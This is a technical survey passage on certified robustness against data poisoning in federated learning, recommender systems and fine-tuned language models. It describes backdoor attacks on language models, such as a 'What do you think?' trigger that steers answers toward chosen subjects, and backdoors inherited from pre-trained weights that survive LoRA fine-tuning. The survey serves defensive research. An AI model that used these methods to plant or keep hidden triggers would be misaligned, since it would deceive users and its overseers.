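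Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the training data in one place. The participants, called clients, may be phones, sensors or organizations. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns the change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round. Google has used this method for next-word prediction on its Gboard phone keyboard.

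FedAvg, the usual way to combine the updates, averages them, weighting each by its client's amount of data. A single malicious client can therefore take control of the model by sending a large enough update, without poisoning any data.

### Voting over groups of clients

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed dividing the clients into groups, training a separate global model for each group and having these models vote on every input. Each group can use any aggregation rule. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the original method of forming groups by random sampling and added a version with disjoint groups.

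In the disjoint version, the server hashes each client's user ID to one of k groups. A malicious client can therefore affect only one of the k models, and the formula from deep partition aggregation (DPA) gives the certified radius, now counted in clients.

The server assigns client IDs at registration, and clients can't change them. A hijacked client therefore stays in its group and counts once, whereas an altered example in DPA counts twice.

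In the random version, the server draws m of the N clients for each group, without replacement. If r clients are malicious, the share of possible groups that contain at least one of them is

q = 1 − C(N − r, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. As in bagging, the prediction is safe as long as q is less than half the gap between the label probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. The 2021 paper proves that this is the best possible guarantee without assumptions about the training algorithm. With few clients, the defender can train a model for every possible group and get exact probabilities. Otherwise the defender has to estimate them from a sample of groups.

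### A thousand clients and 500 groups

With 1,000 clients and 500 models, each disjoint group has two clients on average, and each random group has exactly two. The table shows the certified radius for three possible votes, assuming the winner also wins ties. The random version allows a 0.1% chance of error over 10,000 test inputs.

| Votes for winner and runner-up | Radius, disjoint groups | Radius, random groups |
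|---|---|---|
| 500 and 0 | 250 clients | 270 clients |
| 400 and 50 | 175 clients | about 103 clients |
| 300 and 100 | 100 clients | none (abstains) |

Random groups do better than disjoint ones only when the vote is nearly unanimous. As in bagging, random groups gain from collisions but usually lose more to the margin for estimation error. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on the datasets where they used 500 groups, with the disjoint version certifying more predictions against few malicious clients and the random version certifying more against many.

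With few groups, the random version can't certify anything. For a dataset with 30 clients and 15 groups, even a unanimous vote of 15 models isn't enough to show, at this confidence level, that the winning label's probability is above one half. When Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on random pairs of these 30 clients, the certified accuracy stayed above zero against up to eight malicious clients, but each client had to help train about 33 models.

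### Accuracy and communication cost

On MNIST, with the training images spread evenly over 1,000 clients, FLCert with 500 disjoint groups had a certified accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients. Those clients hold about 6,000 of the 60,000 images. DPA's example-level certificates could not cover an attack of that size, since even 3,000 partitions can certify at most 1,500 insertions or removals.

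The 2021 experiments used random groups of ten clients. Certified accuracy was 88% against 20 malicious clients and zero against 61. With groups of ten and 500 models, even a unanimous vote is certified against at most 60 malicious clients, compared with 270 for groups of two. Group size thus involves the same tradeoff as partition size in DPA.

Clients in practice hold different kinds of data, so Cao and colleagues also tested uneven splits. They divided the clients into ten sets, one for each digit, and sent half of each digit's images to its own set and the rest to the other nine. With this split, the highest certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 74%, with disjoint groups. They also tested image classification on CIFAR-10, activity recognition from the phone readings of 30 people, and next-word prediction on Reddit posts by 80,000 users. In the last two datasets, each person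 is a client. A single model trained with FedAvg was more accurate on all five datasets without an attack, but its certified accuracy was zero against one malicious client.

Voting over disjoint groups need not cost the clients anything extra. A client's communication and computation depend on how many rounds it takes part in:

- With a single global model, the server trains for 1,000 rounds and picks a tenth of the clients each time, so a client takes part in about 100 rounds.
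- With 500 disjoint groups, every client in a group takes part in every round. If each group trains for 100 rounds, a client again takes part in 100.

With this equal amount of training per client, certified accuracy on the uneven MNIST split was 73%, one point below the highest the groups reached with longer training. A group needs fewer rounds because its model has to fit the data of only about two clients. The 2021 experiments used much more training, an average of 15,000 rounds per client, because each client belonged to five groups on average and each group trained for 3,000 rounds.

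A phone that predicts words by vote without contacting the server would have to store and run 500 networks instead of one. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel.

Disjoint groups also need repeatable training, as DPA does, because the proof assumes that a group without malicious clients would have trained in exactly the same way if there had been no attack elsewhere. With real phones, a fixed random seed isn't enough, because the model also depends on which clients are online in each round.

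### How to form the groups

The hash decides which clients train together, and an unlucky grouping could leave some groups with very little data for some classes. Cao and colleagues repeated the uneven MNIST experiment 50 times with different seeds for the hash and the training, and certified accuracy varied little. *CARVY-FL* (August 2026), however, reports that when clients' data differ, random grouping can make certified accuracy highly sensitive to which groups are drawn.

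*CARVY-FL* replaces random groups with anticlustering, which puts dissimilar clients together so that the groups resemble one another. On image classification, this tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping and improved robustness against real attacks by about 11%. SS-DPA similarly distributes its images evenly, but there the attacker couldn't change the images that determined the order. Any grouping based on clients' data must meet the condition from the DPA section that a malicious client can't move honest clients to other groups by misreporting its own data. Hashing client IDs avoids this problem.

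Group size also limits the choice of aggregation rule. Many federated systems use rules that ignore outlying updates, such as taking the median of each parameter. These rules are undefined for groups of two, so Cao and colleagues tested them with 200 groups of about five. Against existing attacks, a single model trained with such a rule generally matched or beat the vote when few clients were malicious, but the vote did better when many were. The exception was FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one the server computes from a small clean dataset. It held up well with or without a vote.

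Robust aggregation rules often come with proofs, but these cover the model's parameters, not its predictions. *VFEFL* (2025), for example, bounds the distance between the model learned under attack and the best model, for any number of malicious clients. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Even when the bound holds, a small change in parameters can switch the predicted class of an input near a class boundary.

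A defender with clean data can tolerate more attackers than voting can. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one honest client and an honest server with a trustworthy dataset. The paper proves a bound on the gap between the method's loss and the best possible loss, but it doesn't certify individual predictions.

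### Groups of learning agents

In federated reinforcement learning, the clients are agents that practise in their own environments and send updates to a shared policy. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, assign agents to disjoint groups by hashing their IDs, train one policy per group and let the policies vote on each action. When the policies choose from a fixed list of actions, the certificate is the same as FLCert's.

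For continuous actions, such as how hard to push, they replace the vote with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. If r of k groups contain malicious agents and r is less than k/2, the chosen action moves by at most

2*u*(k − r) / (k − 2r),

where *u* is the largest distance between the original choice and any policy's proposal. With five groups, one malicious agent can shift the action by up to 2.7 times *u*, and two can shift it by up to six times *u*. The guarantee is useful only when the policies nearly agree.

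Their experiments used three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 30 agents in five groups. They designed a new attack that changes the direction of the combined update as much as possible. On the pole task, the attack cut the reward of FedPG-BR, a robust rule designed for this setting, from 500 to 101.4, but with the vote the reward stayed at 500.

The theorem doesn't explain this result, because five groups can certify an action against at most two malicious agents and the attack used nine. If each group had six agents, only about one random assignment in 6,500 would have left three of the five groups free of malicious agents. The aggregation rule inside each group must have accounted for much of the robustness, and the fact that FedAvg remained vulnerable even with the vote supports this. The experiments are good evidence that grouping helps in practice, but they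 test attacks far beyond those the certificate covers.

### Why a list needs its own certificate

A recommender system learns from a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and suggests to each user items they haven't rated. Researchers call this top-N recommendation, where N is the length of the list of suggestions. Here, N is instead the number of genuine users, and each list has ten items.

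*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) guarantees a minimum overlap between a user's recommended list and a chosen set of items, whatever ratings a limited number of fake users submit. If the set is the list recommended without an attack, the guaranteed overlap measures stability. If it is the set of items the user is interested in, the overlap gives a lower bound on the quality of the recommendations. A certificate for a single label has to show that the winning label keeps its lead, but a list has several right answers, and a user interested in 20 films doesn't mind which of them appear or in what order. Trying to certify that the whole list stays the same would almost always fail, because the tenth and eleventh items are often nearly tied.

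PORE adapts bagging to recommendation:

1. Draw m users at random, train a base recommender on their rows of the table, and repeat this many times.
2. Let each base recommender suggest one item to every user in its sample. It suggests nothing to users outside the sample.
3. For each user, rank the items by how many base recommenders suggested them and show the top ten.

Each base recommender can suggest more than one item, but Jia and colleagues found that suggesting only one gave the most robust lists against larger attacks, because each poisoned recommender then casts only one vote.

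Suppose there are 943 genuine users, each base recommender trains on 200, and a user has one item they would really like. Of all possible samples, 4% lead to a suggestion of that item for this user. Ten other items get 1% each, and no other item gets more. An attacker now adds one fake user with any ratings they like:

- About 78.8% of the samples don't contain the fake user and give the same suggestions as before. The wanted item therefore keeps at least 3.2% of all samples.
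- About 4.5% of the samples contain both the user and the fake user, and the attacker controls what these suggest to the user.
- If the attacker uses them all for one rival, the rival gets about 5.3% and overtakes the wanted item.
- To push the wanted item off the list, however, the attacker has to lift ten rivals above it. The ten get 12.4% between them, an average of about 1.2%, so at least one of them stays below 3.2%.

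The wanted item stays on the list, and the same argument works for two or three fake users but not for four. A certificate designed for single labels would compare the wanted item only with its strongest rival and guarantee nothing. PORE's theorem generalizes the calculation to several wanted items. For each possible overlap, it compares the weakest item that has to stay on the list with the group of rivals that would have to displace it, and it gives the largest overlap that is safe.

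### Results on film ratings

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. One of its smaller versions has about 100,000 ratings from 943 users, and another has about 1 million from 6,040 users. The researchers trained on three quarters of each user's ratings and treated the remaining films the user had rated as the ones that interested the user. Precision is the share of the ten recommended films that are in this set, and recall is the share of the set that is among the ten.

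With no attack, the table compares PORE with a single recommender trained on all the ratings. The two base algorithms are item-based recommendation, which finds items with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalized ranking, which learns to rank the items a user has chosen above the rest.

| Ratings | Base algorithm | Precision, single | Precision, PORE | Recall, single | Recall, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
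| 100,000 | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
| 100,000 | Bayesian ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| 1 million | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 million | Bayesian ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |

Voting barely reduces recommendation quality here and in one case improves precision by four points, although each base recommender trained on only 300 of the 943 users or 1,000 of the 6,040. Image classifiers lose far more accuracy when they train on a fraction of the data. Users with similar tastes probably provide much the same information, so a recommender can work well without most of them.

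Jia and colleagues define certified precision as the guaranteed overlap between the recommendations and the user's films, divided by ten and averaged over the genuine users. To measure it, they used smaller samples, of 200 and 500 users, and 100,000 base recommenders. They needed this many because a user's own row is in only about a fifth or a twelfth of the samples, and the votes are then spread over thousands of films. PORE substantially outperformed an extension of the ordinary bagging certificate that treats each item separately. On a version with 10 million ratings, the bagging extension provided no guarantee against even one fake user.

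Measuring an attack by its number of fake users makes each unit very powerful. A fake user in the smallest dataset can rate all 1,682 films, adding as many ratings as about 16 average users. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting ratings per user could lead to larger guarantees, since genuine users rarely rate so many films and a platform could easily spot those who do.

PORE doesn't prevent an attacker from promoting a product. If the certificate guarantees three good items in a list of ten, the attacker might fill the other seven places. A seller who wants one item on as many lists as possible needs only one place on each. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to find an upper limit on how many genuine users see the promoted item.

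### One attacker with many accounts

Certificates stated as a number of malicious users rely on accounts being hard to get. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker can simulate many fake smartphones on one powerful computer. With 500 disjoint groups, 251 malicious accounts in different groups are enough to defeat even a unanimous vote. An attacker who can't influence the account IDs would need about 350 accounts to reach 251 groups. Adding honest clients doesn't raise the limit unless the defender also adds groups. The Reddit experiment used 500 groups for 80,000 users, so 251 accounts are only 0.3% of the total.

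PORE tolerates fewer fake accounts. In the smallest MovieLens experiment, three fake users affect about half of the samples, and in the next smallest, eight do. An attacker could create more than eight accounts on a film site that lets anyone register with an email address.

A defender could group users by something harder to get in bulk than an account, such as a verified phone number or a payment card. All accounts with the same phone number would go to the same group, and the certified radius would be measured in phone numbers rather than accounts. Splitting by time, as in temporal aggregation, would also help against someone who registers thousands of accounts in one week. Identity checks matter less when the clients are a few known hospitals or banks, but having few clients also means few groups and a small radius.

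Strict identity checks don't stop an attacker from hijacking genuine accounts. FLCert covers this case, because its radius counts any client that turns malicious. PORE's theorem covers only added users and assumes that genuine users' ratings stay the same, so its guarantee doesn't cover a hijacked account that changes its old ratings.

PORE also assumes that the defender starts from clean ratings, since its theorem covers only fake users who join a clean table. If the table already contains fake users, the certificate doesn't show what the system would have recommended without them, whereas a DPA certificate also holds for data that are already poisoned. A defender using PORE would need to compute the certificate on ratings from trusted users.

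In federated learning, the server also has to be honest, since it assigns the IDs, forms the groups and combines the updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) considers a corrupted server as well as malicious clients. Its public bulletin board lets clients or outside auditors check that the server combined the updates as prescribed. A similar check could support FLCert's certificate, but auditors would also have to verify how the server assigned clients to groups, because a server that put the same malicious client in every group could control the vote through that client alone.

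## Text generation by fine-tuned language models

Developers usually pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. The fine-tuning examples often come from vendors, contractors and users, so they carry some of the same risks as ratings from strangers. A defender can divide these examples among many copies of the pre-trained model, fine-tune each copy on its share, and combine the copies' outputs by voting.

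### Voting on the label of a text

The earlier certificates apply unchanged to models that only classify texts, but they offer little protection against backdoors because an attacker usually plants the trigger in many training examples. In a set of 5,823 comments labelled toxic or normal, poisoning 1% means altering about 58 comments. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) would need at least 116 partitions to outvote them, with about 50 comments each.

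*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) splits up the words instead of the examples. A hash function assigns each word to one of a few groups, always the same group for a given word. Each base model receives only its own group's words from every text, sorted in a fixed order, with the text's label. This is feature partitioning applied to text, so a one-word trigger reaches only one model and the DPA formula gives a certified radius in trigger words. The sorting also protects against triggers that rearrange a sentence.

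The table gives certified accuracy against a one-word trigger when the attacker also relabels the poisoned texts.

| Task | DPA, 1% poisoned | Bagging, 1% poisoned | Word groups, 1% poisoned | Word groups, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0% | 0% | 39.04% | 36.18% |
| Toxic comments | 12.40% | 5.23% | 62.32% | 60.06% |
| News topics | 0% | 0% | 75.89% | 74.98% |

With seven groups, no prediction can be certified against more than three trigger words, and each model must classify a text from a jumble of about a seventh of its words. All the models also train on the same labels. Pei and colleagues relabelled texts at random in these tests, so the figures don't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to change. This limitation doesn't apply if the attacker leaves the labels alone.

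Partitioning by example can still work well in practice. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared several defenses and found that a variant of DPA was the most effective, though it takes a lot of compute because it trains k models.

### Why a certified label isn't a certified answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An ensemble can vote on every token, with each base model proposing a next token and all of them continuing from the one with the most votes. DPA gives each of these votes a certified radius, but the radius for the tenth token is guaranteed only if the first nine stay the same. The same problem arises for the actions of a reinforcement learning agent.

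A language model also has far more possible outputs than a classifier. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens, many of them harmless variations on one another. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker compare two answers about cleaning a kitchen counter. One begins with "You" and gives safe advice, and the other begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Changing the first token from "You" to "To" is harmless in itself, but DPA would count it as a successful attack.

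They therefore define two separate properties:

- An output is stable against attacks of size r if no such attack can change any of its tokens.
- An output is valid against attacks of size r if no such attack can make the ensemble produce a specified harmful output.

If the clean answer is harmless, stability implies validity, because the attack can't replace that answer with the harmful one. Validity can hold for much larger attacks than stability can.

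### Making one particular token win

DPA certifies stability for a single token. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker has to change to make a particular target token win. The attacker's best strategy is to keep taking a vote from whichever other token currently has the most and giving it to the target. As in DPA, each poisoned example can change one model's vote.

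Suppose 20 models split their votes 10, 6 and 4 among tokens A, B and C, and a tie leaves the current winner in place. The attacker wants C to win.

| Votes changed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

C wins after four changes. Displacing A takes only three, because moving three votes from A to B gives B nine votes to A's seven. The certified radius is therefore two for stability and three for validity against C. A token with no votes would need six changes to win, since the attacker has to take votes from both A and B.

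The formula printed in the paper adds the votes that C already holds and returns seven, or five if the tokens are numbered from zero, instead of four. Either value would wrongly certify the output against an attack of size four. The proof describes the right strategy, so a defender can count the changes directly, as in the table. The error is smaller when the target has few votes.

### From one token to a whole answer

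There are three ways to extend these certificates to longer outputs.

As with the actions in a reinforcement learning run, a passage is stable up to the smallest radius of any of its tokens. For validity, the defender gives the models the prompt and the preceding part of the harmful sentence at each position, then counts their votes for the next token to get a radius. An attacker has to force every token of the sentence, so the largest of these radii is enough to protect against the complete sentence. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest, which is more cautious because it also covers an answer that already begins with part of the harmful sentence.

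This method makes the best use of the votes, but it is slow because no model can start on the next token until all of them have voted on the current one.

In phrase-by-phrase voting, each model writes, say, five tokens on its own, and the ensemble then votes on the whole phrase. The models wait for one another only once every five tokens. For validity, where the defender has to prompt every model again at each position, this cuts the number of prompts by a factor of five.

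Voting on a whole phrase instead of on each token can make the certificate larger or smaller. If 12 of 20 models begin with "I" and eight with "Sorry", the lead on the first token is only four. But if all 12 write the same phrase and the other eight each write a different one, the lead on the phrase is 11. The certificate shrinks if a different three models dissent at each position of a five-token phrase. Each token then wins by 17 votes to three, for a radius of at least six, but only five models write the entire winning phrase, so its radius is at most two.

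At the start of an answer, the measured guarantees for five-token phrases were similar to those for single tokens. The guarantees grew for later phrases because the models tended to converge on standard refusals, which does not make the answers more useful.

In a conversation with several turns, a user may ask "Are you sure?" after receiving bad advice, and the attacker may then need the ensemble to repeat it. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective integer program to this case, since one attack has to succeed on several prompts at once. But the program still doesn't protect any particular answer, and their experiments applied it to batches of 100 prompts, not conversations. In a conversation, the second prompt contains the first answer, so the defender would also have to count the votes that follow a harmful first answer.

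### Five hundred models choosing a tool

The largest experiment concerns AI agents that call external tools, such as a payment service. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100 examples. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each partition. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Every valid tool call other than the one the ensemble chose counted as unsafe.

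| Ensemble | Correct tool | Median certified radius | Time per answer on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, one model | 40% | none | 0.3 seconds |
| LoRA on all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| LoRA on the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

A radius of 249 is almost the maximum of 250 for 500 models, and it equals 0.5% of the training set. The paper describes this as protection against an adversary who modifies 0.5% of the data. But its definition counts insertions and removals, so altering one example counts as two changes, and the guarantee covers at most 124 altered examples, about 0.25%.

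TPA probably adds little here. If any other valid call counts as harmful, the attacker's easiest target is the runner-up, so the radius is the same as DPA's for a classifier with 150 classes. Validity is easiest to certify when the harmful outputs can be listed, but the task is then close to ordinary classification.

The median also includes wrong predictions. The ensemble chose the wrong tool for a third of the test cases, and the vote in some of those cases may have been nearly unanimous. From the published figures, certified accuracy at an attack size of 249 could be as low as 17%. The accuracy measure counts only the choice of tool, so a call to the right payment service with the wrong account number would count as correct.

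With 100 examples for 150 tools, each model has less than one training example per tool on average. Much of the agreement among the 500 models must come from what they all learned in pre-training, including any shared mistakes.

Fine-tuning all 500 models took under two hours on a single graphics processor, so the main computational burden is at prediction time. Running the models one after another takes 150 seconds, at 0.3 seconds each. Running them in parallel would reduce this to 0.3 seconds but require as much computation. Freezing the first 13 layers lets the models share those layers' computation, which made answers up to 5.9 times faster but lowered accuracy by 13 points and the median radius by 86.

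### Preference tuning with 20 partitions

Developers also fine-tune models on pairs of answers where people have marked which one they prefer. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's preference data on helpful and harmless answers into 20 partitions and trained a model on each with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. They tested three small models with about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters.

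The table shows how often the first token is certified stable and the average number of tokens certified stable at the start of an answer, under a plurality vote and under a run-off between the two leading tokens.

| Model | Vote | First token, size 1 | First token, size 5 | First token, size 9 | Stable tokens, size 1 | Stable tokens, size 5 | Stable tokens, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
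| OLMo-1B | Plurality | 94.64% | 70.21% | 45.54% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.33% | 62.01% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plurality | 86.30% | 45.23% | 9.60% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.62% | 42.41% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plurality | 91.81% | 67.41% | 22.54% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.79% | 53.86% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

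Run-off election gains up to 45 points in text generation, compared with three or four on image datasets. Many tokens can plausibly begin an answer, so votes scatter, and a run-off uses the scattered votes. Even so, the eight-token stability mentioned in the paper's abstract applies only to an attack of size one. Against five poisoned examples, the certificate covers three to five tokens, often less than a clause.

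Validity can be certified for much longer. The harmful target was the dataset's own helpful but potentially unsafe answer to each prompt. Against five poisoned examples, the ensembles were certified not to continue that answer for an average of 18 to 22 tokens. Against nine, the average fell to eight or nine tokens. The certificate covers only that exact wording, so an attacker could still teach the same dangerous advice in other words, and nobody can list every way of phrasing it.

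The collective certificates for validity look too good. For Gemma2-2B, they cover 95.5% of first tokens against nine poisoned examples, but the individual certificates leave 34% of first tokens exposed to an attacker who changes seven votes. An attacker who poisoned nine of the 20 partitions at random and could control those votes would on average force at least three quarters of the exposed tokens, which is the first token on about a quarter of all prompts. A valid collective certificate therefore couldn't cover much more than 75%. The integer program as printed mistakenly lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, which would produce such a result. It also reports the share of prompts that the attacker can change as the share that survive. The code behind the figures may differ from the printed program.

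A large radius also doesn't show that preference tuning worked. Twenty copies that had learned nothing from their partitions would agree on every token and have the largest possible radius. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that fine-tuning on example answers is much more secure than preference tuning, but their two experiments also differ in the number of partitions and in the task, and choosing among 150 tools leaves less room for disagreement than writing free text.

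### A backdoor far beyond the certificate

To test the ensembles against a real attack, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data. They changed the preferred answers to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured attack success as how much more often the subject came up than with a model trained on clean data.

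The ensemble of 20 did better than a single model in all 24 comparisons. For OLMo-1B and Tesla, attack success fell from 48.9% to 5.7%, and for Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, from 40.5% to 2.9%. A single Gemma2-2B model was already fairly resistant, with an attack success rate of at most 13.3%, which the ensemble cut to 1.1%.

The certificate doesn't explain these results, since it covers at most nine poisoned examples and an attack that poisons 10% of the data reaches every partition. One likely reason is that attacks get weaker when each model is trained on fewer poisoned examples, as Wang and Feizi found for images. Voting on each token also helps, because the subject appears only if enough models generate it at the same point in the answer.

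The comparison also favours the ensemble because each of its 20 models trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. This kept the total amount of training equal, but a model with a twentieth of the training may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor. Testing one of the 20 models on its own would have shown how much of the improvement came from the vote.

### Poison in the pre-trained model

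As before, the certificates assume that the pre-trained weights shared by all the base models are clean. An ensemble could have a certified radius of 249 against poisoned fine-tuning data and still contain a backdoor inherited from those weights.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor inherited from a pre-trained model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested text classifiers whose pre-trained weights contained backdoors, and the attacks typically still succeeded nearly 100% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on clean data completely removed some backdoors, such as those triggered by headlines about future events, but that others persisted. LoRA makes large ensembles practical because it uses few computing resources, but it may be among the worst methods for removing inherited poison.

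### Reducing the delay

The most direct way to make voting faster is for the voters to share the pre-trained model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) runs 128 sets of LoRA weights on one frozen copy of GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, and they vote on each token. It does this to protect the privacy of the training data, but the structure is the same as in voting defenses against poisoning. Certifying a single fine-tuned model would avoid the vote. Sosnin and colleagues can do this for some networks, but they demonstrated their method on energy, medical and driving data, not on language models.

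Another option is to use the ensemble only to produce training data. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tune one teacher model on the data from each source. The teachers then jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and a student, which is a fresh copy of the pre-trained model, learns from those answers. One of their rules for combining the teachers accepts a change from the pre-trained model's probabilities only to the extent that every teacher has made it. In one test, four teachers all learned to recognize what users were asking for, and up to three also learned to give bad medical advice. The student recognized 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the pre-trained model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of its test answers.

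The student answers as fast as any single model, but it has no certificate. To certify it, the defender would have to get the training prompts from someone they trust and show that no attack within the budget could change any of the answers the student learned from. Showing this is not yet possible because stable passages are only a few tokens long.

Narang and colleagues split the data by source because a dishonest vendor can corrupt every example it supplies, and a certificate that limits the number of corrupted examples can't cover that. Their method requires useful behaviour to have more support among the sources than any harmful behaviour. Under a relaxed rule that required support from only three of four teachers, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one badly trained teacher to 36 in 80 with three. One supplier could create that kind of support for harmful behaviour by posing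 as several.

The certificates for voting assume a fixed dataset, but when developers keep collecting feedback from users, an attacker can see how the current model behaves before submitting more data. Bose et al. (2024) bound the effect of such an attacker in *Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning*, but so far they have illustrated their method only on estimating an average.
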